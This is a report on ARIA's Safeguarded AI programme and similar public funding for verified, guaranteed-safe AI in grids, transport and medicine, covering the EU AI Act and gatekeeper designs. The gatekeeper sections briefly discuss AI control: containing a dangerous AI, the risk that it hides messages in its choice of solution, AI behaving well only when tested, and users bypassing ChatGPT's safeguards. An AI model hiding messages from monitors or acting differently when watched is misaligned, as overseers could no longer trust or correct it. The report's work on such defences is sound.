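# Public funding for safe AI in transport, telecoms, supply chains and medical research

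## What public funders are paying for, and how safety is shown

Several governments pay researchers and companies to make artificial intelligence (AI) dependable enough for work in which a mistake can injure people or stop an essential service. This work includes driving trains, running mobile networks, getting medicines to patients and designing clinical trials. An error rate that is harmless in one job can be deadly in another. A sales tool that got one name in a hundred wrong in its emails to possible customers would offend a few readers, but the company would still gain overall. If a system that sends medicines to 20,000 patients a day made mistakes at the same rate, 200 people a day would get the wrong drug or none, and a missed delivery can be fatal for someone who depends on insulin.

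The seller of the email tool can release it and fix what customers report, but the operator of the medicine system needs good reason to trust it before the first delivery. That reason comes from what engineers call assurance, the work of showing that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Assurance is slow and expensive, and it is a large part of what public funders in these sectors pay for.

### Why a public body might pay

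One argument for public money is that competitors can all use the results. A method for showing that an AI controller keeps a train below its speed limit is useful to every train maker. The company that pays to develop it cannot easily keep the benefit to itself, because once a regulator accepts the reasoning, rivals can submit it for their own trains. Each company therefore has some incentive to wait for another to develop the method.

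Failures also often hurt third parties. A pedestrian has no contract with the maker of an automated car, and a patient rarely chooses the software that schedules a delivery. Companies pay for this harm only as far as courts, insurers and regulators make them. Where that happens slowly or partially, companies will spend less on safety than the public would want.

Approval is also deadlocked. Operators will not adopt a system that their regulator cannot accept, the regulator has no settled way to judge the system, and vendors see little point in gathering evidence for a product that nobody can buy. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a state body that funds high-risk research, looked for sectors in roughly this position when it set up a programme that paid for nine pilots and then lost its larger second phase. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the call for proposals for those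 pilots, sought uses where unreliability was already a serious barrier to adoption and the programme's methods could directly address it.

One objection to public funding is that operators and vendors already have reasons to pay for this work themselves. A railway that injures passengers can lose its licence, and a distributor that loses medicines can lose its contracts. A vendor with convincing evidence of safety can sell where its rivals cannot. ARIA's selection criteria strengthen the objection, because the agency also wanted uses that would be worth billions of pounds if they succeeded. Given that potential value, it is fair to ask why taxpayers should pay before companies do.

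ARIA argued that public funding was needed because the market did not yet believe that AI with safety guarantees would be worth more to the economy than ordinary AI. It designed the applications part of the programme to rebut this view. A working demonstration might change investors' minds, and private money could then take over. To avoid paying for what companies would do anyway, ARIA asked for proposals that differed from technology already in development elsewhere. It also excluded verified software, meaning programs with a mathematical proof of correctness, because it thought the AI community already considered such work possible and valuable.

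The argument from shared results applies only partly to ARIA's programme, because teams kept ownership of the models, software libraries and control systems they built. ARIA asked only for a non-commercial licence to use the teams' data in the programme's more basic research. Rivals could benefit from the general tools and from anything regulators learned from the pilots, but much less from the individual products.

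The objection seems strongest where a grant pays a company to test its own product, which the company would have to do anyway, and weakest where no accepted method of testing exists. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether a grant bought something that no single company would have paid for, such as a new method, a public set of test problems or a regulator's first experience with a new kind of system. The answer is rarely certain, because nobody can observe what the companies would have done without the money.

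### From a hazard to a decision

Safety engineers have a vocabulary for turning a worry into something a regulator can judge. They could use it, for example, to assess an AI that decides how long each light stays green at a road junction. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples for companies, includes an AI system that controls traffic signals, and mentions blocked ambulances and collisions between crossing streams of traffic among the dangers.

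A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm. Here, one hazard is a simultaneous green light for two streams of traffic whose paths cross. Perhaps nobody will be hurt if the drivers are alert. Engineers concentrate on the hazard because they can prevent it but cannot control the drivers.

The next step is to turn the hazard into a specification, a precise statement of which behaviour is acceptable. One such specification is that, for any two crossing approaches A and B, if A is green at time *t* and B is green at time *u*, then *t* and *u* must be at least three seconds apart. This rules out simultaneous greens and forces a pause in which the junction can clear. "Avoid conflicting greens" would be too loose, since it leaves open how soon one light may follow the other. Other specifications limit probability, for example by requiring that the chance of a violation in any hour stay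 below a stated figure.

How low that figure must be depends on the harm at stake. Many industries express this requirement as a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 for how reliable a safety function must be and how rigorously engineers must develop it. The scale comes from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. For a function that works continuously, SIL 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Each further grade is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 allows fewer than one per 100 million hours. A separate scale covers functions that act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, which would meet only SIL 1 if it failed once in every hundred emergencies.

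Testing alone cannot support the higher grades. If failures arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs that chance to fall to 0.05, which happens when *T* is about 3/λ. For SIL 4 this means some 300 million hours without a failure, which would take about 34,000 years at one junction or nearly three and a half years across ten thousand identical junctions. Testing would have to start again after any significant change to the software.

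This is why engineers turn to formal verification, which means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking the steps, that a design has a stated property. At the junction, they would probably place a simple controller between the AI and the lamps to block any instruction that breaks the three-second rule, and verify that controller rather than the AI. The controller has few enough possible states for a computer to check them all. The AI could then misjudge the traffic without causing a conflicting green, but it could still cause a traffic jam. A jam that traps an ambulance is a separate hazard that needs its own requirement.

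A proof that a traffic-light controller meets its specification is only as good as the specification. A car travelling at 10 metres per second crosses a 30-metre junction in three seconds, but a cyclist at 4 metres per second needs seven and a half. Even with a flawless proof, the controller can turn the other light green while the cyclist is still in the middle of the junction. So the evidence also has to include tests of the lamps and wiring, and measurements of how long road users take to cross.

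The developer combines all of this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The argument might be that conflicting greens are the hazard, the three-second rule prevents them, the proof shows that the controller follows the rule, and the measurements show that three seconds are enough. A regulator or road authority then looks for the weak step, which in this example is the cyclists. It could refuse permission, demand a longer pause, or allow the system only at junctions that cyclists do not use and require every instruction that the controller blocks to be reported. This whole process depends on someone being able to list the hazards at the start, which is far harder for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

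### What "high-risk" means in law

A high-risk system ordinarily means one whose failure could do serious harm. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI from 2024, gives the term a legal meaning and requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and arrange for human oversight, among other duties. The legal category includes some uses that pose no physical danger. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists software that sorts job applications alongside safety components in transport and AI in robot-assisted surgery.

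An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is through product law. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the AI must be a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the EU laws in the Act's first annex, and that law must also require an outside assessment before sale. Medical devices and lifts are typical examples. The second way covers eight sensitive areas listed in the third annex, one of which is critical infrastructure. *Recital 55* of the Act says this includes critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

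The rules for AI in infrastructure and many products depend on what counts as a "safety component". The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only improves performance or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

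The European Commission's draft examples class an AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not one that predicts the load on a digital network. The Commission accepts that a malfunction in a system that forecasts electricity grid imbalances could affect the grid's stability, but it excludes this system too because it sees no direct link between the forecast and the harm. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the infrastructure category as a narrow gateway. The medicine delivery system with two hundred daily errors would probably not count as high-risk either, because the supply of medicines is not on the infrastructure list and delivery-planning software is not normally a medical device. A funder who relied only on the legal label would miss some systems whose errors can kill.

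The amending law also changed the dates from which the high-risk duties apply. They were to apply to the sensitive areas from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. The new dates are as follows.

| Where the AI works | Example | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure and the other sensitive areas | Traffic-light control | 2 December 2027 |
| Most regulated products | Medical devices, lifts | 2 August 2028 |
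| Machinery | Safety component of a factory machine | Through machinery law, by 2 August 2028 |
| Vehicles, trains and aircraft | Automated cars | Through each sector's own rules, with no single date |

The Act treats vehicles, trains and aircraft separately because they already had detailed approval systems. Its final provisions, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XIII*, require the EU to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules for those sectors. The Act also leaves much of the assessment to the companies themselves. Among the sensitive areas, outside assessors currently cover only biometric systems, according to the European Parliament and Council, so the maker of an AI traffic-light system would judge its own compliance before selling it.

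The main reasons for the delay were late technical standards and late national authorities. A company that follows an official EU standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research note updated in October 2026, records that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for such standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. This gives some support to the argument from shared results, because a whole market needed a common method and did not get it on time. It does not show that more research money would have prevented the delay.

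Companies cannot count on a further postponement. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that the new dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards being ready. A type of system lawfully on the market before its date is exempt from the duties until its maker significantly changes the design, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Britain is outside the EU, so the Act matters to British developers mainly when they sell to EU customers.

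### Four ways of paying

Governments have used four main instruments to pay for this kind of work, and each buys something different.

- A staged research programme pays many teams for short pilots and then gives larger sums to the few that look most promising. The funder can stop between stages, which limits its losses but leaves teams unsure whether their work will continue.
- Small research grants go to separate projects, often at universities. They suit early ideas and seldom pay for a trial in a working service.
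- In an industrial consortium, companies and research institutes divide up one large project and the government covers part of the cost. The partners bring real equipment and operating data, along with commercial interests in what they publish.
- A regulator's test scheme lets developers try out a product, and the evidence for its safety, under the eye of the authority that oversees it. Participants may receive advice and no cash. The AI Act's name for such a scheme is a regulatory sandbox, and the 2026 amendments give every EU country until 2 August 2027 to have at least one in operation, alone or jointly with others.

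## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme: nine pilots and a cancelled second phase

ARIA planned Safeguarded AI in stages, ending with a system that an operator could use. It paid for nine pilots, cancelled the second stage while the pilots were still running, and turned to cybersecurity.

### The plan in 2024

ARIA published the programme's thesis, its founding document, in February 2024. The programme had a budget of £59 million. Its director, David Dalrymple, was a software engineer who had spent years working out how mathematics could make AI trustworthy. He wanted to build a gatekeeper, a system that lets an AI act only after a mathematical check that the action meets a specification.

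The programme also had a political aim. ARIA later explained that working examples would help build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through gatekeepers. It hoped that success in ordinary industries would change how companies released their most capable models.

ARIA divided the work into tools, machine learning and applications. The tool builders would create software for describing physical systems mathematically and checking proofs about them. A non-profit would receive £18 million to develop AI that could use those tools. The applications teams would test the results in real sectors.

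In August 2024 ARIA offered £5.4 million to about ten applications teams for pilots of 12 to 15 months, or roughly £540,000 each if split equally. A second phase would pay two to four teams to build a proof of concept and then a product ready for use. ARIA gave the budget for that phase as £8.4 million in one part of its call and £8.2 million in another, either of which would have provided about £2 million to £4 million per team. ARIA's most ambitious goal was for an operator to be using such a product in its daily work by 2028.

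The applications teams were to test whether a safety guarantee makes AI more valuable, which the market doubted. The doubt has some basis, because a guarantee takes time and money to produce, and a gatekeeper that blocks every action it cannot verify will block some good ones. If a railway can get permission to use an ordinary AI controller, the guaranteed version may just be slower and more expensive. The guarantee is worth paying for only where ordinary AI cannot get permission, or where its failures would be very expensive. ARIA wanted to find such cases and show that the new systems could beat existing operations on both performance and robustness.

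Teams could apply as developers, who would design a product, or as end users, who would supply information, data and feedback to the developers in their sector. An operator that wanted to build its own system could apply as a developer. ARIA had good reason to want both kinds of team, because a developer working alone can easily prove the wrong thing. A railway operator knows which delays and faults matter, how well its current system handles them, and whose approval a new one would need.

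Companies are often reluctant to reveal such details, so each team agreed with the programme director what it was comfortable sharing. Information marked as confidential could not leave the programme without its owner's permission. These terms probably helped companies be frank, but they also limited what outsiders could reuse.

### Seven criteria for an application

ARIA expected a suitable application to meet seven criteria. Balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid, one of the possible areas it listed, shows the purpose of each criterion.

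- (a) Scalability. The problem must come in versions of increasing difficulty, so that a team can start with something manageable and find out where its methods stop working. A grid team could begin with three power stations and one town, then work up to the whole country.
- (b) Known in principle. The main difficulty must not be an unsolved scientific question, since a proof about a model is worth little if nobody knows whether the model is right. Engineers understand the physics of power grids well, and the trouble comes from the number of parts.
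- (c) Predictable in principle. Small errors in measurement must not grow until they swamp the forecast, because a guarantee would then hold for only a moment. Electricity demand over the next hour usually stays within a range that operators can estimate.
- (d) Need for high trust. Unreliability must be what keeps AI out, or a guarantee would not change anyone's decision. Grid operators have to worry about blackouts.
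- (e) No bias, or a plan to deal with it. If the data are skewed, the model and the specification can be skewed too, and a correct proof will not reveal the problem. Grid data come largely from meters, which make errors but have no social prejudices.
- (f) Large-scale relevance. Success must be worth billions of pounds, which gives investors and operators a reason to pay attention. Electricity supply is easily large enough.
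- (g) An existing baseline. Someone must already do the job in an approximate or expensive way, so that ARIA can measure any improvement. Grid operators already have control rooms and planning software.

A system that chose an antidepressant for each patient could be very valuable and would need a high degree of trust, but it would fail (b) because psychiatrists have no agreed explanation of why a drug helps one patient and does nothing for another. Its data would also raise a problem under (e), because they would come from people who had sought and received treatment. A patient would learn little from a proof that the system followed its model of depression.

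The criteria left room for judgement, so an application's chances could depend on how narrowly a team defined its task. For example, ARIA's list of possible areas included weather prediction. Tiny differences in the weather grow quickly, so a forecast for tomorrow could meet criterion (c), but one for a particular afternoon two months away could not.

### What a pilot had to produce

ARIA wanted each pilot to produce the materials someone would need to build and judge a working product, but did not expect the product itself.

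The most important was a set of graded test problems, each with a mathematical model of the system and a specification. Teams would write the problems by hand or adapt existing ones. In an early problem for the grid, a controller might have to keep three power stations within their limits when one fails. A later one might add thousands of home batteries and uncertain wind. ARIA intended to use the problems as benchmarks for the whole programme and to tailor its AI systems to solve them.

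Teams also had to find data or a simulator, because testing a new controller on a live power grid could cause blackouts. They had to design evaluations of how accurately a model made predictions and how well a controller behaved. Finally, they had to set out a plausible route to deployment, including the people and organisations whose support a product would need.

In the second phase, the chosen teams would have used AI tools from the rest of the programme to write larger models and specifications more quickly. So a pilot's results were most useful to whoever continued the work.

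### The nine projects

Nine teams won funding, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025). In its announcement, quoted in the newsletter *March-April 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, ARIA named AstraZeneca, Mind Foundry and the universities of Oxford, Birmingham and York among the participants.

Five projects covered transport, telecoms, medicine supply or medical research. SAFER-ADS was about automated driving, and Net AI worked on saving energy by switching off mobile cells. SAILS, led by the start-up HASH, was about pharmaceutical supply chains. The University of Birmingham and AstraZeneca worked on manufacturing biological medicines, and Lindus Health, which runs clinical trials, worked on trial design.

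SAGEflex, led by Thomas Morstyn at Oxford, aims to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries through many small AI controllers that learn by trial and error. *ARIA SAGEflex*, a page by Morstyn's power systems laboratory (PSAL Oxford), lists two results from 2026: a way to train such controllers that accounts for the electricity network's limits, and a demonstration that AI data centres could help steady the grid by adjusting the power their chips use.

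Digital Custodians for Ageing Infrastructure brings together Mind Foundry, an AI company, and the engineering firm WSP to develop AI agents that track the condition of structures such as bridges and plan their maintenance. Mind Foundry's *Digital Custodians for Ageing Infrastructure* reports a 48% cost saving, but that figure comes from Windward Inspect, an existing inspection product, rather than the ARIA project.

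Business Process AI, led by Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, is a project that uses PRISM, a tool for analysing mathematical models involving chance, to check AI that automates business processes. At the start of the work, before there were any results, the University of Oxford described plans for safety benchmarks and trials with industry.

The ninth project was SAINTES, for which ARIA's programme page gives no results.

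Several of these teams were tackling the deadlock over approval in their sectors. The University of Oxford says a lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting the kind of AI that SAGEflex uses. Mind Foundry expects that AI for infrastructure will struggle to reach production unless customers and regulators have evidence that it makes the right maintenance decisions. Both teams have an interest in saying so, but their reasoning fits criterion (d) closely.

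### Two cancellations

ARIA dropped the £18 million machine-learning grant first. Its call for the grant, *Technical Area 2, Phase 2* (2025), described a secure facility that would contain frontier AI and use it to produce narrower applications with mathematical guarantees. ARIA had already offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to prepare full proposals.

Dalrymple explained the decision in a November 2025 interview with ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, were consistent with this. He now thought that general models would soon acquire many of the skills that the grant was supposed to develop. Shortly before applications closed, he told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. One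 of the colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked what would happen if they stopped the process immediately. Dalrymple had not realised that this was possible, but he quickly agreed to stop, and so did the chief executive.

ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools. Later events support Dalrymple's forecast. In 2026 the Lean FRO, an organisation that develops the proof-checking language Lean, used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes how the team then proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. The AI had no special training in proving theorems. A separate organisation with £18 million to train a theorem-proving AI would have been competing with products anyone could buy.

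Early in 2026 ARIA also cancelled the second phase for physical systems, because AI had improved faster than ARIA had projected. ARIA concluded that this progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". If developers had not made AI with serious potential for misuse openly available, gatekeepers could have offered a safer way to benefit from it than a general chat service, and the applications teams would have demonstrated that approach.

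That hypothesis is about how companies release frontier models and has little to do with whether a power grid or a medicine factory would benefit from an AI controller with a guarantee. ARIA did not say that the pilots had failed or that guaranteed-safe AI had no extra economic value. The second phase would have provided much of the evidence on economic value, so the doubt ARIA set out to answer in 2024 remains largely untested.

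Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser. In her new thesis of May 2026, she gave another reason for the change, which was that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient to AI. It would build open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and models, and demonstrate the tools first in cybersecurity.

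ARIA still wants to reach physical systems as its tools improve, including energy, transport, telecoms, supply chains and medical devices. It has raised the possibility of another applications call in 2027, but the programme is due to finish at the end of that year. The original pilots took up to 15 months, so a new call would leave time for at most one more round.

### The helicopter that attackers could not take over

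The case for cybersecurity begins with the fact that an attacker needs only one usable chain of flaws, while a defender has to protect every way in. AI makes those flaws easier to find. ARIA gives the example of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, which found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Dalrymple was particularly concerned about power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once had their own wires now run over the internet.

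A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, whereas testing can find individual ones. If a program is proven never to write outside its own memory, no input an attacker finds can make it do so. ARIA's main evidence that this works outside a laboratory is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a project the US defence research agency DARPA ran in the 2010s. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

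HACMS teams used formal verification to protect the software of real vehicles, including a helicopter that could carry a crew. One verified component was seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what each program can access). A proof shows that seL4's code follows its specification, so on a suitably designed aircraft, an attacker who takes over the camera software should be unable to use it to reach the flight controls.

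DARPA had a red team of professional attackers try to break the protection. In the best-known test, the attackers started with access to one part of the helicopter's computer system and still could not take control of the aircraft. This was a harder test than an attack from outside, because it assumed that some of the software had already failed.

The result is less relevant to AI controllers. The seL4 proof can help keep an intruder away from the flight software, but it cannot show that the software chooses a safe path. HACMS is therefore a much better precedent for ARIA's cybersecurity work than for its original plan, which needed accurate models of machines, people and physical processes.

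Verification also took a great deal of work. The seL4 proof took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or fewer than 350 lines per person per year. CompCert, a verified version of a compiler (the software that translates programs into instructions for a processor), needed six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. At those rates, few companies would verify a large product.

AI could change this because a small, trusted program can check a proof, whoever or whatever wrote it. An unreliable AI can fail thousands of times without making a proof that passes any less reliable. ARIA points to a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications in which general-purpose models had to write both a program and a proof that it was correct. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

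### The cybersecurity projects

ARIA opened a £20 million cybersecurity call on 20 May 2026. It planned to pay three to six "blue teams" about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build and verify important software, and one red team £2 million to £3 million to attack it. In each eight-week cycle, a blue team spends six weeks building and verifying, the red team attacks for a week, and the last week is for studying the results and choosing the next target. A project running from September 2026 to the end of November 2027 would have time for about eight cycles.

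The red team is there because a correct proof can still miss an attack, for example if it depends on a false assumption about the hardware. ARIA also excludes some kinds of attack from its argument, such as tricking an employee into giving away a password.

By late November 2026 ARIA was funding eight projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Another call for blue teams opened in September, with decisions due on 30 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice for applicants. In early December ARIA was still accepting proposals but had not set dates for the next round.

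### Was ARIA right to stop?

ARIA had not promised the pilot teams more money. It had said from the start that it would choose only two to four projects for the second phase and that newcomers could apply. At least five of the nine pilots would therefore have missed out even if the second phase had gone ahead. A public body also wastes money if it keeps funding a plan it no longer believes in.

There was also a practical argument for cancelling the second phase. Its teams were supposed to use AI from the machine-learning part of the programme, which no longer existed. General models could perhaps have replaced it, but ARIA would have had to redesign the phase around them while its mathematical tools were still being built. Cybersecurity projects can also produce results faster. A team can attack and revise software within eight weeks, whereas a change to a medicine factory or a railway may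 need months of approval before testing.

ARIA's stated reasons for cancelling the physical applications are still weak. It had said it would base the decision on what the pilots produced, but it announced the cancellation before they had finished, and gave reasons related to frontier models and cyberattacks. ARIA met the teams quarterly, so it must have known a good deal about their progress. If what it learned influenced the decision, ARIA has not published it, so other funders cannot learn from it.

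The choice of cybersecurity also fits poorly with ARIA's earlier position. In 2024, ARIA excluded verified software because it was already well accepted, although it planned a separate call open to the field. Two years later, it made verified software its first priority. ARIA can reasonably reply that verifying small programs is familiar but verifying industrial software at high speed is new, and that AI has made the danger more urgent. Open-source security tools also benefit many people who would never pay for them, which is a good argument for public funding.

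But private interest in the field is growing, as ARIA notes. Dalrymple expected frontier AI companies to welcome problems such as verifying a firewall, because the companies could use these problems to train their next models. No comparable group of companies is ready to write specifications for bridge maintenance or drug supply. ARIA may therefore have moved its money from work that few others would fund to work that others were starting to fund.

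Lack of money does not explain the choice, since the cybersecurity projects are receiving more than twice the budget of the cancelled phase. For about the cost of one cybersecurity team, ARIA could have funded a second-phase team to continue its strongest pilot and collect some evidence on whether a safety guarantee is worth paying for. Dropping the machine-learning grant looks right, but ending the whole second phase for physical systems looks like an overcorrection.

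When ARIA cancelled the phase, it said it was considering extensions for a small number of teams that had made exceptional progress, which could repair some of the damage. In late November 2026 its programme page still carried that statement but listed no team that had received an extension. According to the page, the SAILS team is working with industrial partners to build and test products. ARIA has not named an operator that uses a result from any of the nine pilots in its daily work.

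## How a gatekeeper is meant to guarantee safety

The gatekeeper in ARIA's plan of February 2024 was a way to get safe behaviour from an AI that nobody fully trusts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) made the general case for this approach three months later. Its 17 authors included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Nora Ammann, who now runs ARIA's programme.

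### From a world model to a fallback

The first step is to build a world model, an explicit mathematical description of how the controlled system and its surroundings behave. For a power grid, it might cover how electricity flows, how often lines fail and how demand varies with the weather. In ARIA's original plan, general-purpose AI systems would read papers and data and suggest additions to the model. Human experts would review every change, as programmers do with shared code.

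They can do this only if the model is readable. A neural network trained on a grid's records might predict the grid's behavior well, but nobody could inspect its assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 and put such a black-box simulator at level 1. Level 3 is a model of causes and probabilities that experts have fully audited, and level 4 requires a proof that the model agrees with the laws of physics.

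Next, the people with a stake in the system agree on a specification. ARIA's sample specification requires a chance below 1 in 10,000 that someone comes to harm who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. An AI that never did anything would meet this requirement, so a useful specification must also include what the system has to achieve. Choosing 1 in 10,000 over 1 in a million is a decision about acceptable risk that mathematics cannot settle. ARIA wanted to develop ways for different groups to make such decisions together.

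An AI then designs a controller and a certificate for it. In ARIA's 2025 version of the plan, this AI could be too dangerous to release, so it would work inside a secure system and send out only its solution and proof. Even then, it might hide a message in its choice among correct solutions. To prevent this, Ammann proposed in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay from early 2025, requiring a proof that the solution is the only one that meets the requirements. The AI could then only give that solution or decline. Most control problems have many good solutions, so she would also accept a limit on how much information the choice could carry.

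A small, trusted program checks the certificate. Checking a certificate can be far easier than finding one, just as multiplying two large numbers is easier than recovering them from their product. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can be a few hundred lines long, short enough for people to inspect. If the check fails, the AI can learn from the case where its design failed and try again.

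While the approved controller runs, a monitor compares new measurements with the world model. If demand on the grid jumps to a level that the model rules out, the proof no longer applies, and the monitor hands control to a simpler fallback. Switching everything off is not always safe, so a driverless car on a motorway, for example, needs a fallback that can slow down and pull over.

One design, the black-box simplex architecture, runs a check before every action. The main controller may act only if the fallback could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the fallback takes over immediately, and the previous check has already shown that it can recover from that point. Each check covers only the next step or two, so nobody has to prove that the main controller will remain safe over years of operation.

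### A battery that must not run out

Suppose an AI controller manages a clinic's backup battery by deciding when to buy electricity and which equipment to run. In the world model, the reserve rises by one unit each hour with probability 0.6 and falls by one with probability 0.4, whatever happened before. The battery starts with 20 units, and the specification requires the chance of it ever reaching zero to be below 0.1%.

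The AI offers the following function as its certificate, where *x* is the number of units left:

V(*x*) = (2/3)^*x*

V works as a danger score. It is about 0.0003 at 20 units, 2/3 at one unit and exactly 1 at zero. The checker has to confirm that V is never negative, that it is at least 1 at the point of failure, and that from any other point it does not rise on average. The first two are obvious. For the third, the average value of V an hour later is

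0.6 × (2/3)^(*x*+1) + 0.4 × (2/3)^(*x*−1)

= (2/3)^*x* × (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 3/2)

= (2/3)^*x* × (0.4 + 0.6) = (2/3)^*x*

which is the value it started with. A few lines of algebra have covered every possible reserve.

A supermartingale is a quantity that never rises on average. By Ville's inequality, a supermartingale that is never negative and starts at *v* has at most a *v*/*c* chance of ever reaching a higher level *c*. Here *v* is (2/3)^20 and *c* is 1, so the chance of ever running out is at most (2/3)^20, or about 0.03%, which meets the specification.

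An example with 10,000 clinics that have identical batteries shows why the inequality holds. Their danger scores add up to about 3 at the start, and the total cannot rise on average. Each battery that runs out contributes 1 to the total, and no score is negative. So on average, at most about three batteries can ever run out.

Engineers use the same reasoning for moving machines. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) applies it to controllers that must handle random disturbances.

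The AI could have found V by trying functions of the form *r*^*x*. The average of V stays level when 0.6*r*² − *r* + 0.4 = 0, which gives *r* = 2/3 or *r* = 1. Both are valid certificates, but *r* = 1 shows only that the chance of failure is at most 100%. More complicated systems need a computer search. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) turns the search into a type of problem that computers can solve efficiently.

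The model so far puts no limit on how much the battery can hold. If the limit is 50 units, then at 50 the reserve can fall but not rise, so V goes up on average and the checker rejects the certificate. The rejection is correct, because a run of bad hours long enough to empty a battery of limited size will eventually occur. A guarantee can then cover only a fixed period. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) describes a version of the method that allows V to rise slightly at each step and limits the number of steps. For the 50-unit battery, this version gives a chance of failure of at most 0.033% over 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years.

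### A valid proof from a wrong model

Suppose the clinic uses more electricity than the experts thought, so the true chance of gaining a unit is 0.55. If we again ignore the battery's size limit, the chance of ever running out is (0.45/0.55)^20, or about 1.8%. This is sixty times the figure in the guarantee and eighteen times what the specification allows. The proof is still valid, but it applies only to a battery with a 0.6 chance of gaining a unit.

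The checker would have caught an error in the proof itself. If the AI had offered V(*x*) = (1/2)^*x*, which implies a failure chance of about one in a million, the checker would have rejected it because the function's average rises by 10% every hour. But the checker uses only the model and the certificate, so it cannot detect that 0.6 should be 0.55. Finding that error requires measuring the real battery. The model's form could also be wrong, since it treats each hour as independent and a heatwave can bring many bad hours in a row.

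A monitor can do some of the measuring. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes tests that work like bets against a model. For the clinic, the monitor could start with an imaginary £1, lose a twelfth of its money whenever the reserve rises, gain an eighth whenever it falls, and raise an alarm if the money reaches £1,000. If the true probability of a rise is 0.6, the money stays level on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 1,000.

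The alarm is slow, though. If the true probability is 0.55, it takes about 1,300 hours, or eight weeks, to sound on average. The batteries that run out do so after 200 hours on average, most of them before the alarm sounds.

For this reason, it would be better to have the battery level trigger the fallback. Suppose the fallback takes over permanently when the battery first drops to 10 units, and disconnects everything except essential equipment. If this raises the chance of gaining a unit to 0.7, the chance of running out falls to about 0.003%, even though the model of the main controller was wrong. In exchange, the clinic accepts a 13% chance of losing its less essential equipment at some point. The 0.7 is also an assumption, but a fallback that does very little is usually easier to model.

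### The case for guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that powerful AI needs this kind of proof because testing alone, the main alternative, cannot show that a serious failure is sufficiently unlikely. Their example is ChatGPT. Its developers evaluated it for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI could also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

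They also argue that a world model makes assumptions explicit. A regulator who reads that the chance of gaining a unit is 0.6 can ask where the number came from. In an ordinary AI controller, the same assumption may be hidden in the training data, where the regulator would struggle to find it. This is probably the most persuasive part of the argument for sectors where companies already have to submit safety cases.

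Another argument is that the model may be simpler than the controller. The rules of chess fit on a page, while a program that plays chess well is very hard to understand. This is less clear for a busy street, where a model has to allow for what pedestrians and other drivers might do.

The authors expect later guarantees to cost less, because a new AI can reuse an existing model, specification and set of tools. A train maker that often updates its software for the same railway could benefit a lot. A funder that supports many sectors would save less, since a model of a railway can't be reused for a medicine factory.

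### Can a model be good enough?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a programmer who maintained a software-testing tool with about a million users, argued in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only replaces the problem of showing directly that the AI is safe with the problem of showing that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking what could go wrong and why.

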